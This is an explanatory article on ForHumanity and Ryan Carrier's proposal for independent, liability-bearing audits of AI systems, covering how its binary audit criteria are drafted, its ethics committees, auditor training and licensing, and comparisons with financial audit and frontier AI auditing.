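# ForHumanity: Ryan Carrier's independent audit and certification of AI systems

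## What ForHumanity means by an independent audit, and why it wants one

ForHumanity is a US charity, with a sister association in France, that writes rules for auditing AI systems. It wants outside auditors to examine these systems much as accountants examine a listed company's books, and to tell the public whether each system passed. Volunteers draft the rules, mostly from existing law. ForHumanity trains people to apply them and licenses them to firms that would do the auditing.

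Its founder, Ryan Carrier, spent 25 years in finance. ForHumanity's biography, *Ryan Carrier*, lists jobs at Standard & Poor's, the International Finance Corporation (the World Bank's private-sector arm) and the Australian bank Macquarie, followed by his own hedge fund, Nautical Capital, which used AI in its trading. He closed the fund in 2016 after eight years. On the Pondering AI podcast episode *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, he said he had survived it without thriving. He remembers 2016 as the year of Cambridge Analytica, of Facebook's influence on elections, and of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned racist within a day. His sons were four and six. He was used to a business where everyone managed risk for a living, and one whose motto was "move fast and break things" scared him. So he started a charity with "no money and no plan", only a mission statement: to examine the downside risks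 of AI, algorithmic and autonomous systems (which ForHumanity calls AAA systems) and reduce them as far as possible.

Carrier first wrote about independent audit in 2017. In *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation*, Carrier (2019) proposed an organisation with dedicated staff for ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity, and a SAFEAI seal that companies could print on their packaging after passing an audit. He later said in AI Data & Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity* that ForHumanity was still one person in March 2020.

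By its own count, ForHumanity grew quickly after that. Carrier (2021), in *Infrastructure of Trust for AI*, a guide to who does what in his scheme, counted over 300 contributors in May 2021. He gave the interviewer a figure of more than 2,200 people from 98 countries, and told the podcast 2,500. The newest count, in ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026), is "3200+". These figures probably reflect sign-ups more than work done, since Carrier wrote in an essay for Communications of the ACM that joining takes only a contact address and a signature on a code of conduct.

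### What counts as an audit

Carrier is strict about the word "audit". Reid Blackman, who advises companies on AI ethics, recalls in the notes to a podcast episode, *How Do We Audit AI?*, that Carrier once told him to stop saying he did AI "audits". Carrier and Shea Brown, who heads the company BABL AI, explained the reasoning in a short paper, *Taxonomy* (2021). They complained that people were using "audit" for any deep look at an algorithm, although accountants had long used it in a narrower sense. In that sense, an independent audit is a check against fixed outside rules by a party that did not help the client comply and that answers to the public for its verdict.

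Suppose a company trains its own large language model and sells a tool built on it that ranks job applicants. The company could get several quite different services and advertise any of them as an audit.

A company could have its own staff review its hiring tool and publish what they find. This is self-assessment, and even careful staff are judging their employer's product. The company could also hire a consultant, who may know more about bias in hiring than any auditor. The consultant finds faults, suggests repairs, trains the staff and later checks the tool again. The contract is only between the consultant and the client, the results are private unless the client chooses otherwise, and the consultant makes no formal statement of compliance for which anyone could hold it liable. ForHumanity calls this work a pre-audit service when it prepares a client for a later audit. Carrier doesn't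 object to the consulting itself, only to publishing the consultant's report as a "bias audit".

A testing laboratory might instead check whether the language model can help an intruder break into a network, and report how often it succeeds. This would measure what the model can do, but it would not show whether the hiring tool complies with data protection law or whether anyone at the company is responsible for monitoring it after release.

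In an independent audit as ForHumanity defines it, the company (now the auditee) would hire a certification body, a firm that examines the tool against a published list of requirements and then issues or refuses a certificate. The auditee pays, but the auditor works on behalf of the third parties who will rely on its verdict. The auditor gives no advice during the audit, reports in public, and is liable if it certifies falsely. ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems* rules out certifying anyone as partially compliant. Carrier and Brown concluded in 2021 that most services on the market were assessments or consultancy at best.

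Others still define "audit" differently. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria, which would include much of what Carrier excludes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reserves "third-party audit" for work by journalists, researchers and others who have no contract with the company being audited. ForHumanity's auditors do have such a contract, so they would not qualify.

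*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, is the closest rival to Carrier's idea. It proposed audits for the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, those no more than a year behind the state of the art. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had founded a nonprofit, AVERI, to press for such audits. The auditor would verify the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. To do so, it would interview staff and see much that the public cannot, such as the model's internals, training records, and minutes of who decided what.

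The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor still relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 brings more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a look at risk across the whole organisation.
- AAL-3 takes still less for granted. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at this level.
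- AAL-4, also out of reach for now, would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

ForHumanity has no such scale. Its auditor gives a yes or no, and takes more on trust than the top of that scale would allow. Under Carrier's guide to roles, the auditee pledges to disclose every system that needs certifying, and if it hides one, the failure is the auditee's. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and adjust the scope when they find something, while ForHumanity wants to leave the auditor as little to decide as possible. The two schemes could still fit together, because Brundage and colleagues say auditors need meaningful standards to audit against, and they leave out companies that only deploy somebody else's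 model, which are most of the companies ForHumanity writes for.

### Carrier's argument

Carrier argues that people neglect their controls unless an outsider is going to check them. In his view, the outsider needs uniform rules that it did not write, must have no other business with the company, and must be liable for false assurance. He wants governments to make such audits mandatory for every high-risk AI system, and he cites financial audit's record of some fifty years as evidence that the arrangement produces trust. Others share the general idea, and he co-wrote an academic article on it with Winfield, Yeong and colleagues, *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (2021). But the full argument, from careless staff to a legal mandate, is his own, and some of its steps are much stronger than others.

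Carrier's claim about human nature is the easiest to accept. He thinks that most people mean well and do things properly, but skip the controls when they get busy or the boss wants the work by next week. In his view they need someone to check, just as pupils finish their homework because a teacher will look at it. He cites no study, but Brundage and colleagues offer something closer to evidence. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. The same paper describes pressure inside AI companies on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. This evidence shows that outsiders help, but the institutes were looking for unknown faults, while an auditor with a fixed list checks the items on it.

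In Carrier's main example, Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its use of biometric data. Carrier is certain that complying with the law would have cost far less, perhaps a hundredth as much. But he admits that he has no idea what Meta earned from the practice, and that it may have been more than the penalty. If it was, Meta profited from breaking the law, and being too busy doesn't explain why it didn't comply. A company in that position could also accept a bad verdict from an auditor, unless it lost customers or the right to sell as a result.

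The case for outside rules is that an auditor who writes the rules can bend them for a client, and buyers can't compare verdicts from auditors who use different rules. So each of ForHumanity's audit criteria allows only two answers, "compliant" or "not compliant". ForHumanity adds that a liable auditor faced with an ambiguous rule will play safe and presume non-compliance. But binary criteria make the audit rigid. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and a company that knows exactly what the rules forbid can do everything short of breaking them. Some questions also have no yes-or-no answer. In 2019, Carrier dealt with those by leaving them out of the audit, or by requiring the company to disclose what it does and letting the public judge.

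Liability is harder to carry over from accounting. An investor who loses money on false accounts can put a figure on the loss and seek to recover it under securities law. If the hiring tool was wrongly certified and rejects a qualified applicant, she may not know that the tool rejected her. If she finds out, she still has to show that the false certificate caused her loss, which was only a chance at a job. Carrier's guide states that the auditor is liable for false assertions of compliance, but a sentence in a guide or a clause in a licence does not by itself give her grounds to sue. The auditor is also not fully independent, because the auditee pays for the audit. Carrier criticised the same arrangement at credit rating agencies in 2019.

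Carrier argues that audits should be compulsory because a fine comes after people have suffered harm, whereas a compulsory audit makes companies comply beforehand. A second reason, from Brundage and colleagues, is that if only careful companies submit to audits, they bear the cost and careless ones undercut them. Until governments act, Carrier hopes companies will adopt audits voluntarily, as he says they did with accounting rules. By his account, the accounting profession set up the Financial Accounting Standards Board in 1973, companies adopted its rules voluntarily, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission later made reporting compulsory.

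The history is closer to the reverse, because the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required companies that sold shares to the public to file audited accounts some forty years before the board existed. Carrier's own guide quotes a member of the committee that designed the board, who suspected that his colleagues saw it as a "last chance" to keep rule-writing in private hands. The profession was defending its place in a market that the law had created. ForHumanity is trying to build the profession first and has no such market yet, so the precedent supports Carrier's demand for a mandate much better than his hopes for the years without one.

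### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Carrier holds up financial audit as a model, so he has to explain Enron, which he does at length in his essay for Communications of the ACM. Enron was an American energy company with about 29,000 staff and claimed revenues of nearly $101 billion for 2000. Its executives set up separate entities, known as special purpose vehicles, to take risks and costs off its balance sheet, and used them for hedges in which Enron was in effect betting with itself. This made the company look far healthier than it was. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had also advised on these structures. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. By Carrier's account, the advisers who had just designed the arrangements told the firm's audit partners how to treat them. Enron collapsed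 in late 2001, and many of its employees lost both their jobs and their pensions.

Carrier concludes from this that auditing failed because the auditor was no longer independent. Congress fixed the problem in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which he paraphrases as a rule that an auditor may not advise the company it audits or benefit from it in any other way. ForHumanity writes that rule into its licences. His version improves on the act by being stricter. The act bars auditors from a list of services, such as bookkeeping and valuation, but allows others, including tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them first.

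Separating auditing from consulting would have removed the $27 million conflict, but Andersen would still have stood to lose the other $25 million if it refused to sign. The act also created a public board to inspect auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Carrier's essay credits independence with the repair and doesn't discuss the inspectors, so it is hard to know how much of the trust he admires comes from independence, the part he has copied.

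His second reply is that Enron was an outlier. He says thousands of companies are audited every year without fanfare, and he contrasts the scandal with "the 99.99% of regular audits", a figure for which he cites no source. But an audit that attracts no attention is not necessarily sound, since Enron's attracted little until 2001. Carrier concedes in the 2019 article that the same thing happened at WorldCom, another company whose accounts Andersen audited.

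Carrier's account of how the Enron fraud was discovered is more awkward for him than the scandal itself. He says investors and analysts called out the fraud after studying Enron's disclosures. They could do this because listed companies publish pages of figures, which outsiders can check for inconsistencies. AI companies publish much less, and Brundage and colleagues think that many of the details should stay confidential. If a certification body went wrong as Andersen did, fewer outsiders would be able to notice.

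Carrier and Brown also cite Andersen to show that liability can seriously harm an auditor, since its liability "effectively bankrupted the firm". But liability was only part of the cause. Prosecutors charged Andersen in 2002 with obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and its clients left. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, little of the firm remained. Andersen's reputation had been very valuable because every listed company needed a respected auditor to sign its accounts, whereas nobody yet needs such a signature for an AI system in the same way.

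To his credit, Carrier says plainly that fraud will "ALWAYS" defeat a transparent system, because bad actors can use clear rules to work out how to get round them. He wants a system for companies that are willing to comply, and expects markets and the courts to catch the rest eventually. This aim is reasonable, though more modest than the comparison with financial audit at first suggests.

### Auditing without settled rules

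The analogy with financial auditing has a deeper problem, which Carrier partly recognized in his 2021 guide. Accountants master one narrow, deep subject, while an AI audit covers law, ethics and cybersecurity, so teams of specialists will have to share it. AI also changes faster than accounting. An accountant who trained in the 1970s would still find much of that knowledge useful, but Carrier compares the pace of change in AI to rewriting the tax code every few years.

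He says less about disagreement over what counts as harm. Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 50 of every 100 men and 38 of every 100 women, so the women's rate is 76% of the men's. ForHumanity's 2026 procurement guidance defines "adverse impact" as a selection rate below a fairness threshold, offers 70%, 80% and 90% as examples, and leaves the choice to an ethics committee. The tool would meet a 70% threshold but not an 80% one. Unless local law sets the threshold, two competitors could sell identical tools and record opposite findings, and an auditor who checks only that each followed its own threshold would pass them both. The verdicts would then not be comparable, which is what uniform rules were supposed to make them.

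Accountants also accept estimates from management, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and make the company explain them in the notes. Carrier's preference for disclosure in grey areas follows the same practice. But a company eventually learns whether its estimate was right by seeing which customers pay. No later event will show that 70% was the wrong threshold, because the argument is about what fairness requires.

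Financial audit is only one possible model. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and found that their designs varied a great deal. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make anyone accountable for algorithms, and that much depends on the institutions around the audits. Carrier would agree up to a point, since he has drawn up roles for accreditors and governments as well as auditors, though someone still has to fill those roles.

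Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu argued in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, that where audit standards are vague or missing, a company can claim credit for an audit without facing real scrutiny, much as polluters have done with green labels. They wanted anyone who proposes an audit to specify who performs it, what it examines, why, and by what standard. ForHumanity answers these questions more fully than most, and it was complaining about loose use of the word "audit" before their paper came out. But it is still open to criticism over what its audits examine. A certificate for the hiring tool could be accurate about the company's committees and thresholds, and an applicant who saw it would very likely think somebody had found the tool fair.

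## How the audit criteria are written and what they demand

ForHumanity drafts its audit criteria in a shared spreadsheet. Anyone who joins can read the drafts, comment on them word by word and suggest new criteria. ForHumanity makes the comments public so that members can gather support for a change. Under ForHumanity's *Authored work acceptable use standards*, the volunteers donate their share of the rights to ForHumanity, which owns the result.

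Most of the discussion happens in Slack channels, each devoted to one law or subject. According to its *EU AI Act* project page, ForHumanity has analysed every version of that law since 28 April 2021, a week after the European Commission proposed it. Another group has met weekly since February 2023 to study software that employers use to hire and manage people. According to ForHumanity's *Projects*, this group has defined 62 uses for such software.

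To turn a law into criteria, the drafters break it into separate yes-or-no demands, define the key terms, and specify what kind of evidence the auditor needs. Laws differ between countries and change often, so many criteria refer to "Relevant Legal Frameworks" instead of a particular article. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) explains that criteria tied to every law would be too brittle to maintain. The phrase saves the drafters a lot of rewriting, but each company then has to work out which laws apply to it.

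### Who has the final say

Members can comment, but ForHumanity decides what to change until it declares a text "locked". The Fellows, volunteers whom ForHumanity chooses for "extraordinary commitment", manage the projects and the review of the criteria. They also regularly elect most of the board's directors from among themselves. Under ForHumanity's *Code of Conduct*, either the executive director or the board can exclude any member, who may then appeal to the other. In 2021 Carrier was both executive director and chairman, so anyone he excluded would have had to appeal to a board he chaired.

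Once a regulator has approved a scheme, ForHumanity can only propose changes, and the regulator decides whether to accept them. Certification bodies and auditees can also ask ForHumanity to amend or suspend a criterion. The executive director answers these appeals, sometimes with the help of a few Fellows, and a successful appeal holds for one year. He is supposed to weigh the interest of humanity, the auditee's ability to reduce its risks, and the certification body's own risk in vouching for the auditee. A rejected job applicant cannot appeal this way, though she could join ForHumanity and comment.

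ForHumanity does not separate regular drafters from other contributors in its count, so it is unclear how many people do the drafting. Carrier thanked three people by name and two channel teams for help with a 2021 paper on ethics committees, so the group that works on any one text is probably small.

### Fixed criteria and a moving target

Even well-drafted criteria go out of date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argued that writing fixed audit standards for AI is actively harmful. They point to ChatGPT, which in less than a year moved to a new underlying model and began to accept, then generate, images. A standard written for the first version would have missed much of what the later version could do. Published limits also invite gaming, since a company that finds it costly to reduce bias has a reason to reduce it only enough to stay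 within the limit. Organisations also keep issuing their own standards, and nobody has the authority to retire the old ones.

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent AI Audit Standards Board. It would keep revising the standards together with companies, auditors, regulators and the public, and give guidance on new cases, as the accounting board does.

ForHumanity already does part of such a board's job, since it revises its schemes and lets outsiders comment. But the revisions reach companies slowly, because an auditee has until its next annual audit to meet changed criteria, and a regulator may take even longer to approve a change. ForHumanity also lacks the broad mandate that such a board would need, so its schemes add to the competing standards that Manheim and colleagues complain about.

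A deeper disagreement concerns what an audit is for. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to establish facts, such as whether a developer trained its model on copyrighted work, and to let regulators and the public decide what the rules should be. ForHumanity adds rules of its own. It can make a criterion mandatory, even if no law contains it, because it considers the demand a "non-negotiable imperative" for protecting people. One example is the ethics committee, which neither the GDPR nor the EU AI Act requires.

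### What the auditor asks for

An audit begins with a contract that sets the target of evaluation. A company that wanted a certificate for its hiring tool, for example, would draw a diagram showing where applicants' data enter and leave and which systems process them. It would also have to justify anything it left out of the target. Because the company chooses what to include, it could leave out problematic parts. To guard against this, ForHumanity requires that the target not mislead the people whose data the company processes, or anyone else.

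The hiring tool would fall under "resume scoring" in ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026), a draft that covers any system that ranks, filters or classifies candidates by features of their CVs. The company could ignore the criteria for uses outside its target, such as scheduling shifts. But to get this certificate, it would also have to pass either the EU AI Act scheme or the CORE scheme, which contains ForHumanity's general rules on governance.

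Suppliers may be a bigger obstacle. Under ForHumanity's UK GDPR scheme, a company that gets an AI component from an outside data processor must show that the processor has its own certificate. If the company had built its hiring tool on a model run by OpenAI instead of training one, it could pass only if OpenAI also passed. Carrier said on Pondering AI that OpenAI had "no chance in hell" of passing an independent audit. If he is right, a careful employer could meet all of its own requirements and still not be certified.

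Each criterion contains one of three verbs, which determines what the company has to show:

- SHALL marks a requirement. A company that does not meet it gets no certificate.
- SHOULD marks a recommendation. The company can follow it, or record that it has accepted the risk of not doing so and explain why the risk is tolerable.
- MAY marks a free choice. The company passes by recording what it chose, with the pros and cons.

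Only criteria that use SHALL require a company to do a particular thing. Where a criterion uses SHOULD or MAY, the company can choose what to do if it writes down why.

The auditor can draw on six kinds of evidence: contracts, correspondence, internal logs or databases, procedure manuals, public disclosures and physical tests. The first five are documents or records. ForHumanity counts three activities as physical tests: reading records of past events, watching staff carry out a task, and inspecting the system directly. The certification body chooses among these, so in principle an auditor could certify the hiring tool without running it.

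The paperwork requirements are at least demanding. A general policy does not prove that a company follows it, so the auditor looks for detailed procedures in current use. For a contested decision, the company needs minutes of the debate, evidence that it weighed the trade-offs, a conclusion and a statement of the residual risk it accepted. If it identified a remedy, it must also show that somebody carried it out. A company could still hold a debate for show, but it would be hard to invent a year of minutes and emails without committing fraud.

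### Two committees, or one officer

Much of this paperwork comes from two committees that ForHumanity requires. The Algorithmic Risk Committee needs people who understand bias, privacy, security and model testing. They also watch for concept drift, in which a system gradually moves away from the behaviour it had when the company approved it. The Ethics Committee handles what ForHumanity calls instances of Ethical Choice, which are decisions that depend on values but that developers tend to treat as technical. One example is how far a model may drift before the company withdraws it, because no law sets the limit. Carrier (2021) argued in *The Rise of the Ethics Committee* that developers should not make such choices, since they lack the training and have already put effort into the product.

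ForHumanity acknowledges that one member can dominate a committee, that a committee can become an echo chamber, and that not every organisation can staff two committees. A company may therefore sign a Duty Designation Letter, which transfers a committee's duties to one officer who reports directly to top management. The certification report should note that this arrangement is riskier and less mature.

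This is reasonable for a firm with ten employees, but ForHumanity sets no size limit, so a large company could also use the letter and lose the second opinion that a committee is meant to provide. The certification body prepares the letter, even though ForHumanity otherwise forbids auditors to help their clients comply.

Carrier's idea of an ethics committee is also narrower than the name suggests, as his criticism of Axon's ethics board shows. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, the chief executive of Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-carrying drones to protect schools. On Pondering AI, Carrier complained that Axon's "entire ethics board became activists" and that its members walked out. He thinks they should have advised the chief executive on what the change would mean for staff and customers,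 and that anyone who still objected once the company had decided should have left quietly. He compares the committee's role to that of a therapist, who can have hard conversations because they stay confidential.

Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and they gave a different account. A few weeks earlier, the board had voted eight to four against a much narrower plan, a trial with police. Axon then announced the school drones although members had pleaded with it to hold back. The nine said the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings and would distract from better remedies. They also feared the surveillance the drones would bring, and had lost faith in Axon as a partner. Axon paused the project as they left.

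So the board had given the advice that Carrier says it owed, and the company had overruled it. His remaining complaint is that the members left noisily. He has a point, because executives will not share half-formed ideas with people who might denounce them in public. But in his 2021 paper Carrier called most corporate ethics committees "window dressing", and he criticised Google for letting go of the AI ethicists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. A committee that can only advise, and whose members must leave quietly, could easily become window dressing too. An auditor who read its minutes would find a proper debate and might well mark the company compliant.

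### Children, disability and the risks that remain

Some laws are too vague to turn into a yes-or-no question. The UK's Children's Code, which covers online services that children are likely to use, asks companies to consider the best interests of the child, or "whatever is best for that individual child" in the wording Carrier quotes. ForHumanity deals with this by asking who made the decision and what they knew. A company whose system affects children may need a third committee, with experts on children's rights, health and privacy, including the use of location data and profiling. These experts also assess how an interface influences children without their noticing, and explain the remaining risks in terms a child can follow. This is a sensible way to audit a vague duty, though a well-qualified committee can still get a child's interests wrong.

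ForHumanity is unusually specific about how AI systems come to harm disabled people. Data scientists often delete unusual cases because a model fits the remaining data better. Carrier points out that these cases are often people, many of them disabled or from small minorities. He describes a trade-off between accuracy and inclusion, but part of the gain in accuracy is not real, because the model improves only for people who resemble those left in the data. Carrier says that a company that removes people this way may be discriminating against them and may owe them another form of assessment. ForHumanity also requires design teams, committee members and senior managers to take awareness training on the problem. The minimum is roughly two to three hours a year, which is little time for people who may be new to the subject.

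Carrier wants companies to disclose residual risk as American drug advertisements disclose side effects, briefly and in plain language. A chatbot might warn users, just before they start, that it invents sources. An auditor can check such a notice by opening the product. The comparison works well for chatbot users, who can pick another product, but a job applicant who learns that an employer's software misjudges some people can only accept the risk or withdraw.

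Harm to society as a whole is harder still to audit. Carrier's 2021 paper assigns "societal or existential risk" to the ethics committee because it is too broad for a single ethics officer, yet a Duty Designation Letter could give that job to one person. Manheim and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle questions about societal harm in advance, because society and AI systems both keep changing. They want public discussion to continue after an audit.

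### An invented audit of a CV-screening tool

The following case and its three criteria are invented, though the criteria follow the forms in the manual. A company trained its hiring tool on 20,000 old CVs. Its developers first deleted 400 that showed career gaps of more than three years, because this made the tool's predictions look better. Some of the people with these gaps had been ill or disabled, and others had raised children.

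The first criterion is a SHALL, which requires the Algorithmic Risk Committee to record any group that developers remove from the training data, and the reason. The auditor asks for the log and finds an entry for the 400 CVs. According to the minutes, the committee discussed who these people might be and accepted the risk. The company is compliant, but without the log it would not get a certificate.

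The second is that the company SHOULD warn applicants that the tool is less reliable for people with long career gaps. The company fears that a warning would put good candidates off, so it gives none. It complies here too, by recording this decision and arguing that the risk is tolerable because applicants can ask a recruiter to look at their CV.

The third criterion requires that any rejected applicant who asks for a human review must get one. It calls for a physical test, in which the auditor submits a trial CV, waits for the rejection, asks for a review and watches the request reach a recruiter. The company passes this as well.

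A woman who took four years off with an illness may still rank far lower than she deserves and not know that she should ask for a review. Other criteria might address this. ForHumanity requires companies to correct bias when they use data about protected groups, or data that can stand in for it, and a long career gap can stand in for disability. But the committee has to recognise the connection. If it does not, the auditor must decide whether the committee looked hard enough.

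### How binary is the verdict?

That decision is a matter of degree, though the auditor has to record it as "compliant" or "not compliant". ForHumanity asks for "sufficient" satisfaction of a SHALL and leaves the verdict to the certification body's "sole discretion". One auditor may accept half a page of minutes about the 400 CVs, while another may want evidence that somebody tested the tool on people with career gaps. So BABL AI, which employs auditors trained by ForHumanity, goes too far when it claims in *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* that its criteria-based method "removes ambiguity in the results".

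ForHumanity tries to narrow the differences with examples. In its *Body of Knowledge (BOK)*, volunteers collect compliant documents and bad ones for auditors to compare. Carrier hosts the collection on age verification. The examples guide auditors but don't bind them. If the contract provides for it, the auditor may also report whether compliance is merely sufficient or "mature", which adds some grading to the pass-or-fail verdict.

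Relying on auditors' judgement is not a fatal flaw, since accountants make judgements of the same kind. But it weakens ForHumanity's claim that its criteria leave the auditor little to decide. ForHumanity could test the claim by having ten of its certified auditors assess the same file separately and publishing how often they agreed.

### Gender equality and local law

ForHumanity also adapts some of its criteria to local law. It states in the manual that it upholds gender equality but will leave the principle out of its criteria where a country or regional union does not hold it. It reasons that such moral questions belong to elected officials. Volunteers from elsewhere have no authority to overrule a country's laws, and a regulator would be unlikely to approve a scheme that tried.

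The argument matters most in countries that deny women equal rights, but it is weakest there because many of their governments were never fairly elected. It also undermines the certificate. An auditor in a country without the principle might have no criterion for questioning a hiring tool that shortlists far fewer women than men, yet a foreign buyer who saw the certificate would probably assume that somebody had checked for this.

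ForHumanity defers to local law on some matters, but it treats transparency, disclosure, independence, risk management and ethical oversight as non-negotiable in every jurisdiction. It could add gender equality to that list and accept that some governments would reject its schemes. If it will not, it should at least state the omission on the certificate.

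## Who audits, who trains the auditors and who pays

Even with good criteria, much depends on which firm applies them and what it stands to gain. ForHumanity sets rules on both in its audit manual, from the first contract to the certificate's expiry.

If the company with the hiring tool wants a certificate, it may first pay an adviser to find gaps, write procedures and install ready-made compliance software.

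The company then signs an engagement letter with a different firm, the certification body. This firm draws up a plan that names everyone taking part, confirms the firm's impartiality, and lists the evidence it expects and the access it needs to buildings or networks. Both sides check the scope at an opening meeting. The auditors gather evidence without giving advice. At a closing meeting, they present a report and either a certificate or a non-compliance letter.

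The report records which versions of the software the auditors inspected, on which dates, and any deficiencies that led them to refuse a certificate. The company can take the list of deficiencies back to its adviser and try again. The certification body keeps a copy of the report for seven years.

There is also a public version, but it only has to contain what local law requires. Where the law requires nothing, a company that failed could probably keep the letter private. This is much weaker public reporting than Carrier's comparison with company accounts suggests.

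A certificate lasts 12 months. A takeover, a complaint, a regulator's intervention or ForHumanity's own "cause for concern" may force the company to seek a new one sooner. The certification body can issue a written warning, with a deadline and a remedy, if the company misuses the certification mark, stops keeping records, misses its agreed thresholds or reports a privacy breach. It can withdraw the certificate for most of the same reasons, and also for fraud, regulatory action or a successful lawsuit over the system.

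The two lists overlap, so the certification body has a lot of freedom. If the hiring tool drifted and began to shortlist far fewer women than its threshold allows, the certification body could warn the company or withdraw the certificate, but the manual does not clearly require either. The certification body would be making this decision about a client whose next annual audit it hopes to win.

If it withdraws the certificate, it must tell the company why. ForHumanity plans public lists of certified auditors and accredited firms, but the manual does not provide for a public list of valid certificates, which would be more useful to a job applicant or a buyer.

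### Accreditors and governments

ForHumanity relies on national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, and on governments to watch the certification bodies. The accreditation bodies should check that each firm has the skill, staff and money for the work, publish the names of any they suspend, and regularly review ForHumanity itself. Governments should decide which AI systems to ban and which are harmless enough to skip the audit. They should also enforce the law, hear complaints from the public, and appoint experts to approve or reject the criteria.

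The division of work is sensible, but ForHumanity can't require governments to do their part. Its manual requires accreditation only "as applicable" in each country, so where no accreditor covers its schemes, ForHumanity may be the only outsider checking the auditor. It also offers to help accreditors work out how to accredit firms. They may well need the help, but it makes them a little less independent of ForHumanity, which they are supposed to review.

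### Keeping advice and audits apart

ForHumanity's licences are meant to prevent the conflict of interest that arose when Arthur Andersen audited Enron while also selling it consulting. A firm may sell both advice and audits, but not to the same client within 12 months, and it may not sell an audit client anything else.

Carrier wrote in his 2021 guide that an adviser "shall not be the auditor" for its client, and he set no time limit on that ban. The licence does set one, so a firm that finished advising on the hiring tool in January 2027 could audit it in February 2028. It would no longer be earning both fees at once, but it might be judging procedures it had written.

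ForHumanity also says that advisers and auditors may not "regularly guide clients to each other excessively". It worries that an auditor who keeps getting clients from one adviser will grow comfortable with that adviser's work and stop checking it closely. The aim is good, but ForHumanity doesn't define "excessively", so an auditor would struggle to give a yes-or-no answer to this criterion.

Certification bodies must also let ForHumanity periodically inspect their reports and working papers, the notes and evidence behind each verdict. ForHumanity chooses which files to see. This may be the most valuable of the three rules, because it could catch a firm that has no formal conflict of interest but still accepts weak evidence. However, ForHumanity has very few people to read the files.

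Individual auditors have their own rules, the *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics*, which Joshua Bucheli wrote with ForHumanity's ethics committee. They may not pay for referrals, lobby for an auditee, or accept a fee that depends on a favourable verdict. They also may not audit an organisation if a close relative is one of its directors.

Bucheli acknowledges that an auditee may push for a false pass because a certificate is worth a lot of money to it, while its rivals or critics may push for a false fail. Auditors must report coercion to their firm and to ForHumanity's ethics committee, and should put the independence of the audit above their "personal financial security".

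### ForHumanity University

Only a ForHumanity Certified Auditor, or FHCA, may conduct these audits. ForHumanity trains them on an online platform that opened in January 2022 and uses the trade name ForHumanity University. Everyone starts with a course on the foundations of independent audit, which covers ForHumanity's papers and the general parts of its manual. Students then choose a scheme. ForHumanity lists courses on several, including the GDPR, the EU AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act, New York City's law on hiring software, the Children's Code and disability.

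Most lectures are recordings, and each comes with a quiz of about ten questions. Students who score at least 70% on every quiz may sit the final exam, which is closed-book and supervised. ForHumanity offers it on most Fridays. Those who pass both the foundations exam and an exam on an auditor's scheme become FHCAs. They must keep up with changes in the law and reaffirm the code of ethics each year through quarterly quizzes. ForHumanity can suspend or revoke the credential, for example if an auditor hides a conflict of interest.

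This tests whether people know the criteria, but not whether they can audit. A student could apparently qualify without seeing an audit, whereas American accountants need at least a year of supervised work before they get a licence. ForHumanity says it can "imagine" requiring degrees and apprenticeships later. An apprenticeship would be hard to arrange now, since there are few experienced AI auditors to learn from.

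The foundations course is inexpensive, though its price is not entirely clear. ForHumanity promised at the launch that the course would always be free and that it would charge for exams. A later ForHumanity page, *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS)*, lists two days of training with certification at €120 before tax. Much of that page is still placeholder text, so the price may be too.

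ForHumanity advertises its number of contributors, but its course and certification pages don't give the number of people who have enrolled or passed. Many more people could have enrolled than passed, because anyone can register and watch the lectures.

The US charity's accounts give a rough idea of how many new auditors took exams in 2024. The charity took in $17,137 in fees of all kinds that year, enough for about 130 exams at €120 each, or 65 new auditors taking two exams apiece. The real number could be higher if ForHumanity gave discounts or if its French association collected some of the fees, or lower because the total may include licences.

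Not everyone who earns the credential will work as an auditor. In August 2025 Wells Ye, the founder of the hiring platform EmployJoy.ai, announced his in a press release, *Wells Ye Earns Prestigious ForHumanity Certified AI Auditor Designation* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). He presented it as a step towards a fair hiring platform. Ye may have learned a lot that will improve his product, but the credential shows only what he knows. Nobody at EmployJoy.ai could independently audit its platform, and customers could easily think his certification covers it.

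### Licences, fees and donations

Anyone who makes money from ForHumanity's criteria needs a licence. There are four types:

- one for certification bodies and advisers
- one for makers of software tools
- one for commercial teachers
- one for universities

Licensees owe ForHumanity a fee when their own revenue comes in. The manual doesn't give the rates.

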